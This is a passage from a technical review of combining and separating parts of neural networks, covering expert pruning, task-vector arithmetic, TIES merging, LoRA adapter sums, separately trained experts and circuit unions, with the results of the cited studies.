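The tests differ too. REAP preserved code much better than multiple-choice knowledge, and EMO's main tests are multiple-choice exams. The pruned models are also far larger. With a quarter of its experts, DeepSeek-R1 still has 64 routed experts per layer and well over 100 billion parameters, so pruning may have had more redundancy to remove.

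The method of choosing experts explains only part of the gap. When Ryan Wang and colleagues tried EASY-EP on their standard model, it helped if many experts remained, but performance still fell sharply if few did. DeepSeek-V3 is a partial exception. With a quarter of its experts, its average score fell only from 54.1% to 49.2%, although its coding score fell from 48.5% to 28.0%. A developer can therefore often halve the memory an existing large model needs for one domain, but going much further seems to require different training.

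### Changing or removing a group

Ryan Wang and colleagues also extracted 32 of the model's experts, fine-tuned them separately, and put them back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but less than the 32 experts had on their own, possibly because the router could again send tokens to the other 96, which had not been fine-tuned. Experts trained entirely separately would be even less likely to work well together.

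They suggest that developers could switch off the experts for gambling or dangerous biology. Their experiments test whether a group of experts works without the others, but don't test whether switching off a group removes its knowledge from the model. Some of that knowledge could remain, because the attention layers and the always-on expert are trained on every document, and the groups for health or chemistry may also contain biology. To show that the knowledge is gone, researchers would have to try to restore it with further training, as they did with GRAM.

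Even EMO's groups are much coarser than features. A health group contains knowledge of diseases, drugs and diets, and a developer can't delete only the knowledge of diets unless it happens to be in different experts from the rest. A single expert may also mix unrelated knowledge. *RouterInterp* proposes that each expert in a standard model covers many small, unrelated domains, much as a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated features.

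Smaller experts might divide a model's abilities more precisely. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) studies experts that each read one direction and write one direction. These experts developed clear meanings, and when the same token appeared in different contexts, 86% of the experts it used were different. In a layer with 2,000 activations, such an expert has about 4,000 weights, whereas one of EMO's has more than a million. With experts this small, a developer could choose what to keep much more precisely, but would have to judge far more of them.

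## Combining parts that were trained separately

GRAM's four modules worked in any combination, but they were all trained around the same core in one run. Someone assembling a coding assistant is more likely to find models that different people trained at different times, such as one fine-tuned for Python and another for database queries. The simplest way to combine them is to do arithmetic on their weights.

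### Adding up what fine-tuning changed

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method on which most later work builds. Start with a pretrained model whose weights are θ₀, and fine-tune a copy on task t to get weights θₜ. The "task vector" is the list of changes:

τₜ = θₜ − θ₀

To combine several tasks, add their task vectors to the original weights:

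θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

The developer chooses the scaling factor λ by trying several values on held-out data. The merged model needs no further training and is the same size as the original, whereas eight separate specialists would take eight times the memory.

Ilharco and colleagues tested this on CLIP, an image model, with eight classification tasks that ranged from satellite photographs to traffic signs. Models that combined two tasks kept an average of 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy. The best model that combined all eight kept 91.2%.

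Subtracting a task vector from a model makes the model worse at the corresponding task. In the largest CLIP model, this cut average accuracy on the unwanted task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. These scores don't show whether a little retraining would bring the skill back.

The vectors for different tasks were usually almost at right angles, but even vectors at right angles can interfere by making conflicting changes to the same weight.

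### When two tasks pull a weight in opposite directions

Suppose a model has only two weights, and separate teams fine-tune it for Python and for database queries.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Python model | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Query model | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Python task vector | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Query task vector | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Average of the two vectors | +0.35 | +0.2 |
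| Merged change with TIES | +0.35 | +0.6 |

The two task vectors are at right angles, because 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0. Both vectors raise the first weight, so adding them at full strength overshoots, giving 1.2 when the specialists have 0.9 and 0.8. Averaging them (λ = ½) gives a sensible 0.85, but it sets the second weight to 0.4, far from both the 0.8 that suits Python and the 0.0 that suits queries.

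Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, handle such conflicts in three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep only the largest changes, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero. A model that barely changed a weight then no longer dilutes another model's large change.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total. If both changes to the second weight survive trimming, the total is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4, so the sign is positive.
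3. **Merge.** Average only the changes that have the elected sign. For the second weight, that leaves +0.6.

The second weight becomes 0.8, as in the Python model. It has risen by 0.6, although the query model needed it to fall by 0.2. When two changes conflict like this, TIES keeps the larger one, which works well only if the other task didn't depend much on that weight.

Yadav and colleagues found sign conflicts even between two models, including models fine-tuned for the same task. The conflicts became more common as they merged more models. The table shows average accuracy for two T5 models on language tasks and two vision models (ViT) on image tasks.

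| | T5-Base | T5-Large | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on all the tasks | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| Plain average of the weights | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |

TIES does better than task arithmetic, but it's still 7 to 15 points behind a single model trained on all the tasks. The joint model has the same number of weights as the merged one, so the gap comes from the merging rather than a lack of capacity.

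### More tasks and larger models

Yuanyi Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured 10,866 merges of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At each size they used nine specialists: five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in code. The average loss after merging k of them closely fits

L = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

where N is the size of the model, L∞ is the loss that the merges approach, A sets how much there is to gain by merging more specialists, and b is a small correction. Merging five specialists gave 85% of the total improvement, and six gave 90%. With all nine merged, the average loss was 0.739 in the smallest model and 0.430 in the one with 32 billion parameters. The choice of merging method also mattered less in larger models and with more specialists.

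The loss falls as specialists join the merge, but the theory behind the formula suggests that this doesn't necessarily mean the merged model collects more skills. With equal weighting, each of k specialists contributes 1/k of its change. Averaged over all possible choices of specialists, the merged change is therefore the same for every k, and only the scatter around it shrinks as k grows. The law describes how quickly a merge approaches the average of all nine specialists, not how much of each one's skill survives. Larger models would also have a lower loss without any merging.

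In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the performance on each task survived merging, and their results are much less encouraging. They fine-tuned several language models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, and merged all eight specialists. The table gives accuracy on three of the tasks for Qwen2.5 models, before and after averaging the weights.

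| Task | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive? (SST-2) | 95.4 → 93.7 | 96.0 → 94.5 | 97.1 → 95.1 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 84.2 → 62.6 | 88.0 → 63.2 | 88.7 → 62.4 |
| Does a sentence follow, given what a pronoun refers to? (WNLI) | 73.2 → 38.0 | 78.9 → 19.7 | 84.5 → 12.7 |

The collapse was worst in the largest model. WNLI has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The merged model's score of 12.7% suggests that it was applying another task's way of answering rather than simply having forgotten WNLI.

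Cao and colleagues tested five merging methods, four of which generally failed on the same tasks. They conclude that the success of a merge depends on which tasks it includes and hardly at all on the method. That slightly overstates the result, since the fifth method, DARE, lost at least twice as much accuracy as any other on three of the models.

The two studies are compatible if some kinds of specialist merge better than others. Yuanyi Wang and colleagues trained their mathematics and science specialists on worked solutions in similar formats, many of them written by one model, DeepSeek-R1. The GLUE specialists learned to give different kinds of answers to inputs that look alike. Specialists in Python and database queries might merge well for the same reason that specialists in two branches of mathematics do, but an average loss is not enough to show that they would.

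Public models provide a more realistic test, because their makers never planned to combine them. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four language models (three to eight billion parameters) and scored their merges on 16 general tests. Of six merging methods, only plain task arithmetic reliably improved on the original model, generally by less than one percentage point. TIES merges scored close to the original model. The tests measured general ability, so they could have missed a valuable special skill that a merge kept.

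### When the sum works

For addition to work, each task vector should change the model's outputs on its own task's inputs and leave its outputs on other inputs alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this property weight disentanglement and find that it is the crucial factor in image models. If the changes to the weights are small, a network's output f on an input x is roughly

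f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·τ₁ + ∇f(x; θ₀)·τ₂

where ∇f is the rate at which the output changes with each weight. On an input from the first task, the last term is interference, and it has to be close to zero. Fine-tuning the models within this linear approximation increased disentanglement and substantially improved the merged models.

The interference term depends on the inputs as well as the weights, so comparing two task vectors may reveal little about it. Cao and colleagues found evidence of this when they merged all 28 pairs of their Qwen2.5-3B specialists. For every merging method except DARE, the distance between the two models' activations on the same texts reliably predicted the damage. Four measures of conflict between the weights did not, including the share of opposite signs, which TIES is designed to fix. With only 28 pairs, the study could easily have missed a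 weak effect of sign conflicts.

They also prove that if two models' activations are a distance Δ apart, any merged model's activations must be at least Δ/2 from one of them, so the larger squared error is at least Δ²/4. This limit doesn't determine how much accuracy the merged model loses. The full theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the models has an equally low training loss, which is hard to reconcile with merges that collapse.

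The distance between activations is useful in practice because a developer can measure it before merging. In one group of eight specialists, Cao and colleagues replaced the task that collapsed with a more compatible one, and the worst loss on any task fell from 70.8% to less than 20%. This is some progress towards predicting which parts will combine, but it doesn't help someone who needs the incompatible part.

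### What no sum of the parts contains

A poor merge could result from poorly chosen scaling factors. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine image tasks in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*. Even if each task vector has its own scaling factor, a developer can adjust only nine numbers, while the model has millions of weights. Every model the developer can reach is the original plus a weighted sum of the nine fixed task vectors.

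Merging methods commonly use held-out data to choose the scaling factors. Yang and colleagues instead used that data, a tenth of the original training set, to train all the weights of the merged model. In one vision model, accuracy rose by 9 to 20 percentage points, depending on the merging method. They then isolated the part of the weight change that different scaling factors could have produced. Applying only that part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

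Direct training did better than adjusting the scaling factors, even with one example per class, and it also improved language models with up to four billion parameters. On the image tasks, training the original model on the held-out data, without any specialists, beat three of the four merging methods with their best scaling factors. Training from a merged model gave even better results, so the specialists did contribute.

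This resembles pruning, where a short period of recovery training mattered more than how Michaud and colleagues chose the components. Developers get a good combined model mainly by training the combination. That requires data for every task, but merging is most attractive to people who don't have that data.

### Sums of low-rank adapters

Many fine-tuned models are distributed as LoRA adapters, which leave a weight table W frozen and add the product of two thin tables, A and B:

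W′ = W + AB

For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, A might have eight columns and B eight rows, so the adapter contains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. A developer can store hundreds of adapters for one model and might hope to add together the ones a product needs.

The way of adding them matters. If the developer adds the A tables together and the B tables together, the product is

(A₁ + A₂)(B₁ + B₂) = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁

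The last two terms mix the adapters and belong to neither task. Placing the tables side by side gives only A₁B₁ + A₂B₂, but makes the adapter larger. *LoRI* (2025) trains adapters so that their changes are nearly at right angles, and finds that the side-by-side method causes less interference.

Even the exact sum can fail for the same reasons as any other sum of task vectors. Cao and colleagues combined adapters for Mistral-7B in 25 random groups of eight, drawn from a public collection. In two-thirds of the groups, performance on at least one task fell by more than 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original adapters' performance. Roland and colleagues' four subject adapters had interfered with one another in the same way. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) proposes that merged adapters gradually fill the space of useful changes, so each new one adds less.

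Preventing interference isn't enough to make concepts combine. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) merge adapters that each represent a concept, such as an object and a style, to produce the object in that style. Their method guarantees that the adapters' outputs are at right angles, so neither directly disturbs the other. The concepts still didn't separate and combine as earlier work had suggested they would. In a watercolour of a cat, the style has to affect how the model draws the cat, so the two adapters need to interact in the right way.

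Another option is to change the mixture for each input. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) gives more weight to adapters that seem relevant to the input and almost none to unrelated ones, and reports that destructive interference is not a major effect. This helps when a user asks about Python in one message and recipes in the next, but it helps less when a single request needs two skills, because both adapters are then active.

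### Separately trained experts in one model

A mixture of experts avoids some of this conflict by keeping the specialists' weights apart. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, start by copying one "seed" model several times and training each copy on a different domain, such as code, mathematics or general knowledge. The copies don't need to communicate during this stage, so they can train in parallel on separate machines. The combined model then has three kinds of parts:

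- The feed-forward blocks of every copy become the experts in a mixture.
- The remaining weights, including the attention layers, are averages over the copies.
- A router learns its job while the whole model trains further.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues report that their method balanced accuracy and training efficiency better than the alternatives they tried. One alternative, Branch-Train-Merge, omits the last stage and so never learns to route tokens. Another, sparse upcycling, turns the seed model directly into a mixture of experts and trains everything together.

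The final training stage makes the result weaker evidence that separately trained parts fit together. It gives the model a chance to repair the attention layers, which were merged by averaging, and it teaches the router which expert to use. Ryan Wang and colleagues may have needed such a stage for the fine-tuned experts they put back into EMO.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies the same idea to organisations that can't share their data. Everyone starts from a public model with seven billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens. Each data owner trains a copy on 50 billion tokens of private text and contributes the result as an expert. Training the router on the combined model takes five billion tokens of substitute data and is optional, so *FlexOlmo* relies less on a final stage of joint training than *Branch-Train-MiX* does.

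The full model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters. For each token, it uses four experts and a total of 20 billion parameters. These figures are consistent with the experts sharing about 2.7 billion parameters and each adding about 4.3 billion. Deleting one owner's expert would therefore save about 12% of the memory, much more than deleting one of GRAM's modules. But the combined model does nearly three times as much computation per token as any of the seven-billion-parameter models it was built from, whereas a merged model would do only as much as one of them.

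*FlexOlmo* measures how much performance separate training loses by comparing it with mixtures trained jointly on everybody's data. In a version with four data sets, a joint model with the same compute but half the data averaged 46.3 on a range of tests, while one with twice the compute and all the data averaged 51.5. A separately trained model could therefore match the first joint model and still score about five points below the second.

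### Combining circuits

Task vectors and experts contain everything a network learned from a body of data. Circuits are smaller, and Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested what happens when two are active together. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, alone and in combination. For each operation, they searched for a small circuit by keeping or freezing individual activations, much as Gao and colleagues did. To check the method, they ran it on four networks compiled with Tracr, and it found exactly the right neurons.

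They combined two circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either. On the string A B C, the operations in their most successful case do the following:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat | A B C A B C |
| Reverse | C B A |
| Echo | A B C C |
| Repeat, then reverse | C B A C B A |

The union of the repeat and reverse circuits performed echo with 78% accuracy, though neither circuit could perform it alone. The union of the swap circuit (which exchanges the first and last symbols) and the reverse circuit reached 33% accuracy on shift, which moves the first symbol to the end.

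These abilities are new for the circuits, but they are not compositions in the usual sense. Echo is a third operation, quite different from running repeat and then reverse. If the parts combined like functions in a program, their union should produce the last row of the table, but this test did not cover that case.

The complete network already performed echo with 99.9% accuracy, so switching more of it back on may have restored enough of the echo mechanism, regardless of what the added activations contribute to reversing. Drori's circuit for a rule that the full model had never learned is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Adding an equal number of random activations to the repeat circuit would help to test this explanation.

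Combining circuits also made them worse at the tasks they could do alone. The reverse circuit reversed 96% of strings correctly, but its union with the swap circuit reversed only 45%. All the circuits came from one network that had learned the operations together, so they should have been easier to combine than parts from separate training runs.

There is better evidence that operations share parts. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could all copy a string fairly well, and they contained much of the small copy circuit. This sharing limits how much selecting operations can shrink the network, because copying has to stay if any of the others do. The circuits were also large. The biggest kept 39% of the activations, so combining several could soon include most of the network.

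### From whole tasks to single features

The merged models, adapters and experts all depend on a shared starting model, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose one network has two neurons with input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first detects x₁ and the second detects x₂. Another network has the same neurons in the opposite order. Both networks can work equally well, but averaging their weights gives two neurons with weights (0.5, 0.5), and both respond equally to x₁ and x₂. Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly avoid this problem because their neurons start in the same roles. To combine models with different origins, a developer first has to match up their neurons.

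Moving a single feature would be harder than moving a task vector, even between copies of one model. To transfer the feature "inside a quoted string", a developer would need both the weights that compute it from earlier features and the weights that use it later. A task vector includes the changes to both sets of weights, along with everything else the model learned from the same data.

The closest evidence comes from *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), which finds that adding two task vectors to a model produces activations close to a sum of those from two models with one task vector each. This helps explain why merging works and why Cao and colleagues could predict failures from activations. But the paper uses "features" to mean all of a layer's activations, so the result doesn't show that one feature can be added without the others.

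Steering adds single features, but only to the activations of a model that already has them and can use them. The weight-writing experiment came closer to adding small new parts, though the experimenters had to test each one against the rest.
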